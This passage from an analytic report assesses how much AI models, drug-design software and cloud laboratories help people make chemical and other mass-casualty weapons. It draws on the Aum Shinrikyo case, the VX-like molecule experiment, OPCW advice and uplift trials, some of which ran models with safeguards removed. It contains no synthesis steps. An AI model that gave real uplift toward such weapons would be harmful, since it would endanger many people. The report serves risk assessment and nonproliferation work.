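| Getting a factory to work | Skill | Exposed the flaws in the plan, though people would still have had to build and run the plant |
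| Releasing the agent | Skill, and the weather | Revealed faulty equipment before an attack, without making the wind predictable |
| Having no outside experts | Secrecy | Given a second opinion without letting another person into the plot |
| Leaders who ignored advice | Organisation | Very little, since Murai dismissed a correct warning from his own follower |
| Running out of time before a police raid | Law enforcement | Brought the work further along before the police arrived |

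AI could make the greatest difference where a terrorist group's need for skill conflicts with its need for secrecy. Danzig and colleagues argue that Aum had plenty of money and information, and that its progress depended on how much relevant skill its trusted members happened to have. They expect other terrorist groups to face the same problem. An AI model could supply part of the missing skill without the group having to recruit a stranger who might go to the police. But a company that monitors its model might notice the group's questions and warn the authorities, which would not happen if the group used a library book.

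AI could also weaken police work as a safeguard by saving attackers time, even if it didn't help them hide. Aum's plant struggled for more than a year after it was supposedly complete. If better advice had saved most of that year, the cult might have had far more sarin when the police closed in.

Ryan Stendall, a chemist and AI safety researcher, co-wrote a *Nonproliferation Review* article on how large language models might help people reach the "competency threshold" for a chemical attack. In an interview with the journal's research centre (Bajema 2024, *Author Interview*), he argues that models such as ChatGPT could lower the barriers to developing and using chemical weapons. He calls these weapons the "lowest hanging fruit" for malicious actors compared with nuclear weapons. The models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026, so any limits on their chemistry then are now out of date.

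Modest help from an AI model would most benefit people who fall just short of the skill needed to make a chemical weapon. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who want to make one, 10 already have the skill, 90 fall just short of it, and 900 are nowhere near. Modest help that gives the 90 the skill they lack would make the number of capable people ten times larger, while doing nothing useful for the 900. A better model might help some of the 900 too. Nobody knows how many people are actually in each group.

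Aum also shows that skill can't be judged against a single threshold. Tsuchiya had much more skill than he needed to make a small amount of nerve agent, but the cult lacked the skill to run a factory and repeatedly had trouble with dispersal. A study that tested only whether a model could explain the chemistry would miss the steps Aum found hardest.

### Can instructions replace experience?

Most sceptics expect a beginner with a chatbot to fail in the laboratory for lack of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND), think safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. They cite the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build the bomb he used to attack Oslo in 2011, and past efforts to write down laboratory procedures for viruses. They use these examples to argue that language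 models can put into words much of the knowledge such a project needs.

The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about chemical weapons because making an explosive is different from making a nerve agent. Brent and McKelvey are also mainly concerned with biology. And one success doesn't show how many other people tried something similar and gave up, injured themselves or were caught. But Tsuchiya's quick progress from library to laboratory supports Brent and McKelvey's view for people who already have some training.

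The opposing argument is that an attack requires much more than information. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, summarises recent United Nations and European work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, in which officials stress that attackers need specialised expertise, controlled substances, suitable facilities and a means of delivery. AI advice mainly affects expertise. Someone still has to buy the chemicals, survive working with them, make enough of the agent, and deliver it to the victims in a harmful form. Remote laboratories and the design of new agents might change some of these practical requirements, but an AI that only answers questions does not.

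Terrorists have rarely made chemical weapons, and those who did used them badly. European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models* (2024) goes too far in describing terrorist groups as interested in these weapons but so far unable to create them. Aum made sarin and killed people with it in two cities.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* accepts that language models can make some terrorist activities more efficient, more accessible and larger in scale, but finds limited evidence that they significantly improve what terrorists can do. This judgement covers terrorism in general, from propaganda to attack planning. It depends on what attackers have done with AI so far, which is a different kind of evidence from tests of what current models can teach.

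### Why attackers usually choose something simpler

Danzig and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for how long a competent terrorist needs to prepare an attack: days for a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. Every extra week gives the police more time to discover the plot and the plotters more chances to make a mistake. Simpler weapons can also kill more people. The Norwegian attacker, working alone, killed eight people with a bomb and then shot dead 69 others with ordinary firearms. The total is more than three times the number Aum killed at Matsumoto and Tokyo together.

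Some extremists have wanted chemical weapons. Bergen (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that a Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling in May 2003 approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. By then, Vice President Dick Cheney was already deeply worried about a chemical or biological attack. Bergen nevertheless describes the history of this threat as largely hype.

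Terrorists' known uses of AI fit the same preference for conventional weapons. In an opinion article arguing that the danger is growing, Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Islamic State gives its supporters a guide to AI tools and trains some of them in person. These supporters have used AI mostly for propaganda, but some have also asked it for help with homemade bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to carry them. The article cites a study that found the Nigerian extremist group Boko Haram using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device.

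Known cases may give an incomplete picture, since a failed chemical plot is easier to keep secret than a truck bombing. Attackers' preference for simpler weapons could also change if AI removed much of the extra work a chemical weapon requires. But an attacker can use the same AI model to build a better bomb, and if both weapons become easier to build by a similar amount, most attackers will still have reason to choose the bomb.

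## Can AI design tools and remote laboratories bypass the chemical lists and inspections?

Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State used poisons that armies had known for decades, and Aum bought its own chemicals and built its own plant. Routine declarations, inspections and export checks work best against programmes like these. Such controls rely on the substances of concern already being listed, and on their production leaving a trail of purchases and equipment.

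AI design tools could help people get around the chemical lists by proposing unlisted poisons, or ways to make known poisons from unlisted ingredients. Remote laboratories, which customers operate over the internet, could let people make these chemicals without buying any equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban the resulting weapon, but officials would have fewer signs of it to look for.

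### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The best-known evidence on the first assumption comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. In 2021, it took part in a conference on science and arms control organised by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. For the conference, the company's researchers considered what harm their software could do.

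AI drug-discovery software proposes molecules and scores them on their predicted properties. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reversed this so that the software favoured molecules it predicted to be toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, or 40,000 according to Suuberg (2022) in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*.

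The software generated the nerve agent VX. It also generated thousands of molecules that resembled VX and had even higher predicted toxicity, according to Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. The predictions were based on public data. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented the result as a wake-up call for companies that use AI to find drugs.

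Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design for cancer, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design system, but did not show whether the new molecules were poisonous.

### What "predicted toxic" means

A toxicity model learns from chemicals whose effects people have already measured, for example by finding the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. It then estimates the effect of a new molecule from its structure.

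Software can estimate toxicity quite accurately. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written by an advisory group of specialists, cites software that averaged 87 per cent accuracy across nine kinds of toxicity test. Repeated animal tests gave the same result only 81 per cent of the time.

But even an accurate model produces many false positives when deadly molecules are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidate molecules are as deadly as a nerve agent, and that the model correctly classifies 87 per cent of both the deadly and the less harmful ones. It would flag 870 deadly molecules and 12,870 less harmful ones, so only about one flagged molecule in sixteen would be deadly. If 10,000 of the candidates were deadly, about 43 per cent of the flagged molecules would be.

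Nobody knows what share of the molecules from the 2021 experiment are actually poisonous. It may be fairly high, because so many of them resembled VX, but a program that searches for the highest scores will also pick out the molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates most. The candidates probably include some real poisons, but a chemist would have to make and test them to find out which.

A weapon needs properties besides toxicity, such as stability and a suitable vapour pressure, which measures how readily a substance evaporates. Software can predict some of these too. According to the OPCW group, predictions of vapour pressure are now almost as accurate as measurements.

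### Do attackers need a new poison?

Soon after the paper appeared, Chris von Csefalvay objected in *A different shade of grey* (2022) that the world already has enough chemical agents, and he called the fear of AI inventing more unreasonable. Brackmann and colleagues at Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, who include Cédric Invernizzi, a co-author of the paper on the experiment, are more cautious. They want scientists and arms control officials to watch these tools closely, but they note that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents. Using one of those would be easier than working out how to make a new molecule.

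This argument is convincing when applied to terrorists. Aum had little trouble making a small amount of a known agent, but it struggled with large-scale production and release. A longer list of possible poisons would not have helped with either.

A government might have better reasons to want a new agent. Foreign laboratories might not recognise it, which would make an attack easier to deny. A government can also pay chemists to work through many candidates that fail, and software that discards the least promising ones would save them time.

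Brackmann and colleagues also note that a newly invented poison used as a weapon is still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, so AI cannot create a legal loophole by inventing an unlisted molecule.

### Illegal but not on the list

Because a legal ban does not specify where to inspect, inspectors rely largely on the schedules. A chemical can be known to be dangerous long before it is added to them, as the Novichok nerve agents were.

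Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family during the Cold War, and a chemist from the programme, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed its existence in the early 1990s. Governments were completing the Convention at about that time but did not put these agents on its schedules. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman with no connection to them, died that July after contact with the agent in a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

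In November 2019 the Convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents and a separate group of nerve agents, the carbamates, to Schedule 1. This was their first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and more than 25 years after Mirzayanov's disclosures.

Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent in his samples that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list.

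Using these agents to poison people was illegal whether or not they were listed. Listing an agent obliges anyone who handles it lawfully to declare it, and gives customs officers, police and laboratories a name to check. But a government secretly making a weapon will not declare it even if it is listed. The schedules were therefore never a strong barrier to a state that wanted a new agent and could hide its work, so a large number of new molecules would probably weaken inspections less than one might expect.

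Some of the new molecules might already be on the schedules, because several entries cover whole families of related chemicals. But the OPCW group says that thousands of close relatives of known agents are not controlled, and that some may be just as lethal.

An unfamiliar agent is also harder to detect. Detectors commonly compare a signal with a library of known chemicals, so they may fail to identify one that is missing from the library. Even for the agents added to the chemical lists in 2020, the group found little public information about physical properties, which the OPCW needs to choose suitable detectors and protective equipment for its staff.

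### Unlisted ingredients for known agents

Lists of precursors probably do more to prevent chemical weapons than lists of finished agents, because companies trade precursors for ordinary uses, and a supplier or licensing officer can check orders against the list. If AI found a way to make a known agent entirely from unlisted ingredients, those checks would no longer work.

In retrosynthesis, chemists start with the molecule they want and work backwards to simpler ingredients. Software can now do much of this planning, using large databases of past reactions. The OPCW group thinks this software could reveal "blind spots" in the schedules, and wants the OPCW to use it to find them first.

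One small laboratory study suggests that retrosynthesis tools are useful but unreliable. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025), a record of the advisory group's discussions, describes a master's thesis by Mariella Steinöcker at the Vienna University of Technology, done with the Austrian armed forces. She compared six of the tools on precursors for chemical weapons and tried a few of the suggested methods in a laboratory. Some worked and others failed, partly because the software had made mistakes. She concluded that purity, reproducibility and technical requirements still limited the tools, although they were becoming better and easier to obtain.

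Her study is weak evidence of what a terrorist could do. She was a trained chemist, and she made precursors, which are easier to make and handle than a nerve agent. Her results also come from 2025 tools, so they may already understate what the software can do.

According to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, anyone with a computer and basic coding knowledge can use machine learning in chemistry. Some companies offer retrosynthesis tools with little or no check on who uses them, and other tools are open-source programs that people can run on their own computers.

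### Laboratories for hire

A cloud laboratory runs experiments for customers who may never visit it. The customer writes instructions in the provider's software, robots and other automated equipment carry them out, and the customer receives the results online. Most customers work in fields such as drug development, biotechnology and materials science, where they need to run many experiments in exactly the same way.

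A self-driving laboratory automates some scientific decisions as well as the physical work. Its software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. It is also a remote laboratory if its owner lets outsiders use it from elsewhere.

| | Conventional laboratory | Cloud laboratory | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next experiment | The chemist | Usually the customer | Software, within a goal set by people |
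| Who carries it out | The chemist | The provider's machines and staff | Robots, with help from staff |
| Who buys the chemicals and equipment | The laboratory | Mostly the provider | The laboratory's owner |
| Where an investigator might find evidence | Orders, equipment, notebooks | Customer accounts and submitted instructions | The software's records of its experiments |

A customer of a cloud laboratory could therefore do chemistry without leaving the usual purchase records. The provider buys supplies for many customers, so it would be hard to tell from its orders what any one of them was making.

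Cloud laboratories also complicate export controls. A customer in one country might send instructions to a laboratory in another and receive only data in return. No goods cross a border, though the exchange might still count as a transfer of controlled technology. If the laboratory ships a sample, the rules on goods can apply as well. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, cites cloud laboratories as an example of how several new technologies can combine to make export controls harder to apply.

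Few of these laboratories exist yet. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page lists an April 2025 paper on 15 of them worldwide and how they could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes much higher estimates and warns that exaggeration could drive away allies that biosecurity campaigners need. The small number makes outreach and oversight easier, at least for now.

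### What did the OPCW's advisers find?

The OPCW advisory group spent 2025 studying what AI means for the Chemical Weapons Convention and published its report in March 2026. The group heard 26 presentations, drew on published research, and agreed on 16 recommendations.

The group thinks AI and automation may reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Software can now suggest a method and suitable conditions, and an automated laboratory can carry out some of the practical work and learn from the results.

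At its September 2025 meeting, the group heard about a legitimate system of this kind. On Demand Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses software that guides staff, including non-experts, through making or preparing medicines. It is also developing cameras to check that staff have picked up the right material and carried out the step correctly. A six-month pilot for preparing medicines near patients delivered about 12,000 doses. When members asked about possible misuse, they heard that experts still had to design the process. The system therefore reduces the skill needed to follow a procedure much more than the skill needed to develop one.

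The group's best-known warning is that someone could, in principle, use design software and a remote laboratory to design a complex molecule and have it made without touching the ingredients or operating any equipment. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment might then give officials "only a partial picture".

But according to the record of the OPCW group's meeting six months earlier, members agreed that researchers were still the main users of automated synthesis and self-driving laboratories. Making and handling toxic chemicals still took a good deal of human work and expertise, for reasons of cost, safety and scale, and this limited the immediate risk. That is consistent with the final report, which is mostly about where the technology is heading. Neither document supports the claim that a novice can already get an automated laboratory to make a nerve agent.

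Early worries about technology can also prove excessive. Brackmann and colleagues recall fears that 3D printing would let people make equipment for chemical or biological weapons and so avoid export controls. By 2022, the technology had not developed as people had feared. AI may follow a different course, but the example is a reason to look for evidence of use as well as of what is possible in principle.

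The advisory group did not establish that anyone has used an AI design tool or a cloud laboratory to make a chemical weapon. It also did not measure how much expertise automation can replace, or test whether a cloud laboratory would accept a suspicious order. Its findings support the counter-claim as a reasonable expectation about the future, but they give much less support to the idea that AI is already causing chemical inspections to fail.

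Several of its recommendations would help the OPCW notice if this changed:

- **Automated laboratories:** The OPCW should monitor them formally, keep in touch with their developers, and run exercises on realistic cases.
- **Software vendors:** It should keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to publicly accessible platforms that do not verify users. It should also make these companies aware of the risks.
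- **Signs of misuse:** It should develop indicators that national authorities can use, such as unusual patterns of queries or the production of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason.

The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it could not force a vendor on its list to check customers. A vendor list would also do little about software people have already downloaded.

### Can a cloud laboratory check its customers?

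The OPCW group and the research it cites suggest several ways a cloud laboratory can check a customer before any chemistry begins. The provider can verify the customer's identity, employer and stated purpose, compare requests with official control lists, and have staff review suspicious experiments. It can also restrict access to its platform and record every instruction it receives.

Remote laboratories could make some weapons work more visible to officials than it is now, if providers use their information well. A person working in a private laboratory may buy ordinary supplies from several companies, none of which knows what the others have sold. A cloud laboratory's operator can see the whole experiment before running it, and the laboratory's records could later help the police.

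The checks have limits, though. Comparing requests with a list works poorly for unlisted chemicals, so the provider would also need staff or software that can recognise a dangerous molecule from its structure. An experiment can have both medical and hostile uses, and a customer's false explanation may sound reasonable. Drug companies may also be reluctant to let a provider closely examine their confidential research.

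It is unclear how consistently providers carry out these checks. Some may not know which export rules apply to them, which is why SIPRI stresses making companies aware of the risks. The OPCW group adds that traditional outreach no longer reaches everyone involved because the industry is growing and becoming more varied.

Even a careless provider would remove only some of an attacker's difficulties. These laboratories are mainly for research, and making small samples is very different from producing enough of an agent for a large attack. The attacker would still have to receive the product and release it effectively. A cloud laboratory would have given Aum little help with its factory, which never worked. It could be more useful for an assassination, which takes much less of the agent.

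### How could the OPCW use AI itself?

The OPCW could start by using AI on its own paperwork. About 90 countries send it declarations, and nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, including handwriting. Staff type the non-standard declarations in by hand, which is slow and leads to mistakes. The documents arrive in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Many older records exist only on paper or as poor scans.

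As a result, the OPCW cannot easily search years of declarations for patterns or contradictions. The OPCW group recommends an AI system that would turn the documents into searchable data while preserving exactly what each country wrote. Staff would check the results, and the system would run on computers disconnected from outside networks. The system could, for example, find cases where one country reports exporting a listed chemical but the receiving country reports no matching import.

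The group took much of this plan from the IAEA, which already uses AI to help digitise reports and to help translate and sort public information. IAEA staff still make the decisions, and the OPCW's advisers want the same rule for the OPCW. They suggest starting with a small trial, because confidential data and errors in a country's declaration could cause serious disputes.

AI could also help the OPCW prepare for agents that are not yet on the schedules. The group recommends exploring software that would map the chemicals closest to known agents and predict their toxicity, stability and other properties. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation of the report, includes the risks from unlisted precursors in this work. The OPCW could then suggest chemicals for its members to consider adding to the schedules before anyone uses them. The map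 would be sensitive, since it would also show an attacker which unlisted chemicals might work as weapons.

Similar software can predict the signal that a chemical would produce in a laboratory instrument. After an attack, analysts could compare an unknown sample with these predictions to help identify a new nerve agent, even if no laboratory had ever held the substance. A match with a prediction would be weaker evidence than a match with a real sample. The group also warns that someone might design a dangerous chemical so that AI detection software classifies it as harmless.

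These tools would help the OPCW make better use of the information it already receives and analyse the samples its inspectors collect, but it still would not know what customers ask cloud laboratories to do. None of the group's 16 recommendations would require providers to report these requests to the OPCW, so for now, spotting a suspicious experiment depends mainly on the provider and the authorities of the country where it operates.

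## How much do today's AI models add to what a person can already do?

Design software and remote laboratories are most useful to people who already know what to ask for. Researchers who study uplift ask whether a general-purpose AI model can give that knowledge to someone who lacks it. They have used several methods, listed here from least to most like a real attack.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What it leaves out |
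|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests | Whether a model answers expert questions correctly | Whether a person can use the answers |
| Expert judgement | What specialists expect AI to change | Any direct observation |
| Trials on a computer | Whether people solve written problems better with AI | Physical work |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people do practical work better with AI | Buying materials, keeping the work secret, releasing an agent |
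| Actual cases | What a plotter asked and then did | What the same person would have done without AI |

Most of the trials concern biology, so applying them to chemical and nuclear weapons takes some guesswork.

### Knowledge tests

AI models do very well on written tests of science relevant to weapons. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best models approach or exceed experts' scores on several tests that resemble work on biological and chemical weapons. On one test, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments.

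These scores can overstate what a beginner would gain. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The scores can also understate a model's usefulness because they grade one answer per question, while a real user can spend hours asking follow-up questions and checking one model's answers against another's.

Bengio and colleagues think AI can make expertise less of a barrier by gathering scattered technical information, explaining it and adapting it to the user's problem. Models can even pass on some tacit knowledge, for example by helping someone correct a procedure over live video. But a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Bengio and colleagues report substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk.

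There is a continuing debate about whom AI helps most. If it mainly makes trained people faster, each may get further, but the number of possible attackers hardly changes. That number could grow a great deal if AI mainly helps novices. Chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, and developers publish their results in varying detail or withhold them as too sensitive.

### What weapons specialists expect

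For *Revolution or Evolution* (2025), Bajema and Zarka asked specialists how AI might affect nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes over the next five to ten years. In the year-long study, funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, sent out a survey of about 150 questions and held a workshop to discuss the findings. They favoured people who advise governments because there are few real cases to study and they considered much of the literature speculative.

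They describe AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "efficiency, not accessibility". AI could help a state run simulations, design components and improve an enrichment process, but it cannot produce fissile material or replace practical experience of assembling a weapon. They conclude that AI doesn't significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear programme.

For chemical weapons, they expect "incremental gains, not a revolution". AI can propose new agents, predict their toxicity and help find suppliers, but making a weapon still takes skilled chemists, suitable facilities and large quantities of precursors. Like Brackmann and colleagues, they see little reason to look for new agents while the known ones work.

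The experts broadly agreed that AI speeds up the work of people who already have skills and resources, but does much less to bring novices up to their level. In chemistry, they expected people with some training to benefit most. Several said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. Bajema and Zarka add that greater capability leads to an attack only if somebody wants to use it, and that most attackers have preferred familiar methods.

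Some of this evidence is thin. Most core questions in the survey had 20 to 42 respondents on nuclear weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. The survey's appendix reports that "most" agreed or that there was a "strong consensus", but gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how many people disagreed.

Bajema and Zarka doubt that AI has transformed the danger, but they don't claim that existing controls make concerns about AI misuse redundant. They want governments to strengthen nuclear safeguards and export controls to account for AI, and to test a wide range of models frequently for uplift.

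### Trials on a computer

A controlled trial can measure uplift directly by comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial by the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

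Bengio and colleagues describe Claude's help as substantial. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but they were small and the models they tested soon became outdated. Someone with a good written plan would still have much to do before they had a weapon.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, run for the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests, and novices with AI did better than them on three, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

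The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Some novices were evidently rejecting good answers or failing to ask for them, so they might gain more from the models with practice.

The trial had some weaknesses. Ten of the 57 novices, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with AI and without it. Participants knew when they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found questions from two of the tests online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. But these problems alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold effect. The novices became much better at answering biology questions, but the trial did not require them to carry out an experiment.

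### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps with practical work. Their trial, the largest and longest of its kind, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025 with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

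Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

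The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Far fewer succeeded than anyone had expected.

| Share succeeding | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Three core tasks, as the researchers assumed beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Three core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Three core tasks, actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
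| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The 5.2 per cent is four people, and the 6.6 per cent is five. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had tripled the odds of success, and a 36 per cent chance if it had doubled them.

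A further analysis, not planned before the trial, combined the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed at a task without AI, the central estimate implies that about 28 per cent would succeed with it. The interval runs from about 15 per cent, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to about 52 per cent.

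The trial therefore neither shows a useful effect nor rules one out. The analysis gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little. It also indicates that an effect much above 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely, at least for the models and users tested.

The same analysis estimates a 1.32-fold gain for the whole sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This gives no support for the idea that a 1.42-fold gain on each of the three core tasks multiplies into almost a threefold gain overall.

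We can apply these figures to the earlier invented example, in which 100 groups together had an expected 0.05 successes. If AI multiplied the chance of having the necessary knowledge by 1.42, the expected number would rise to about 0.07. A 2.62-fold increase would raise it to about 0.13. Both increases are much smaller than the tenfold rise in that example, but the larger would still more than double the expected number of successes.

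People with AI also showed signs of greater partial progress. They reached 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than those without it. Counting everyone in the trial, they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Someone with more time might turn this head start into a finished product, but the eight-week trial was too short to test that.

How participants used AI helps explain the modest results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Novices may have been unable to recognise these mistakes. Forty per cent of the participants with AI never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Refusals probably explain little, because the models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect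 dangerous requests.

Zhang's novices used models of roughly the same generation, so the models probably explain little of the gap between a fourfold gain on computer tasks and perhaps a 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. The participants and tasks were different, so nobody can say exactly how much of the gap comes from the physical work. But high scores on written problems are a poor guide to what a beginner can do at a laboratory bench.

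### What carries over to chemical and nuclear weapons?

A novice in a chemistry laboratory would also have trouble recognising a wrong answer and learn some manual skills better from video than from text. The laboratory trial is probably a fair guide to chemistry in these respects.

Its numbers are harder to apply to chemical weapons. Making a nerve agent doesn't require keeping fragile living cells alive, but a mistake can kill the person making it. If Danzig and colleagues are right that chemistry takes less tacit knowledge than biology, a trained chemist has relatively little to gain from AI at this stage. An untrained person might gain more, but might also be more likely to die in the attempt.

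Quantity also matters more in chemistry, because a chemical agent doesn't multiply and spread like a contagious virus, so poisoning more people takes more of it. The trial's participants worked on a small scale with materials the researchers had supplied, so it did not test large-scale production and release, where Aum had the most trouble, or buying chemicals.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind for chemical weapons, partly for legal reasons. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers who tested AI's help with weapons development, or published the results, might break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as making a medicine. A trial in which novices tried to make an ordinary drug, with and without AI, would be better evidence about chemical weapons than another trial with viruses. The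 master's thesis described to the OPCW's advisers tested AI's suggestions in a chemistry laboratory, but its author was already a chemist and it had no comparison group.

Testing how much AI helps with nuclear weapons would be even harder. The closest precedent is the Livermore laboratory's bomb-design experiment, which had no second team for comparison. Repeating it with AI in the United States would probably produce a design that is immediately secret by law, so the public might never learn the result. It also wouldn't test whether AI could help someone obtain fissile material, which is the more important question.

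### When a developer calls its own model dangerous

AI companies now classify some of their models as potentially useful for making weapons. Anthropic, for example, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The second, CB-2, concerns developing new weapons, which takes rarer expertise.

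Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities because it is about as capable as earlier models that the company had "conservatively treated" in the same way. Anthropic has not shown that Opus 5.5 reaches the CB-1 threshold. In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, another September model, the company says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes the threshold.

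A new model can therefore receive the same classification as an earlier one without anyone demonstrating uplift. Anthropic also treats Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, as CB-1, although it used only automated tests to assess the model's chemical and biological abilities. In June, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that Claude Sonnet 5 provided limited uplift to people who otherwise could not make such weapons. It nevertheless gave that model the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Haiku 5.5.

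This caution is reasonable if failing to protect a dangerous model would be much worse than restricting a harmless one. But it means the CB-1 label is weak evidence about how much a model helps. The threshold also combines chemical and biological weapons, so a model may receive the label mainly because of what it can do in biology.

Other developers reasoned similarly in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability, though it acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

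Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 does not reach CB-2. Experts who tested it found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject failed to notice. Anthropic believes these weaknesses prevent the model from replacing scarce human experts.

In June, the company decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but its system card (the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a model), *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It adds that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. This matches what Bajema and Zarka's experts expected, that people with expertise and money would benefit most, and it makes states a greater concern than the trials with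 novices suggest.

Outsiders have difficulty checking how a developer classifies a model's risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relies on tests that need a lot of human work. To repeat them, other researchers would need similar experts and access to the model without its safeguards. The developer also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since a higher classification can mean restricting what paying customers may do.

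### Are the models still too unreliable to help?

Bajema and Zarka based part of their scepticism on the weaknesses of AI models at the time. They described public models as prone to hallucination (producing plausible but false statements) and argued that users need considerable expertise to tell good guidance from bad. Their study came out in September 2025, so the models their experts had in mind are now at least a year old.

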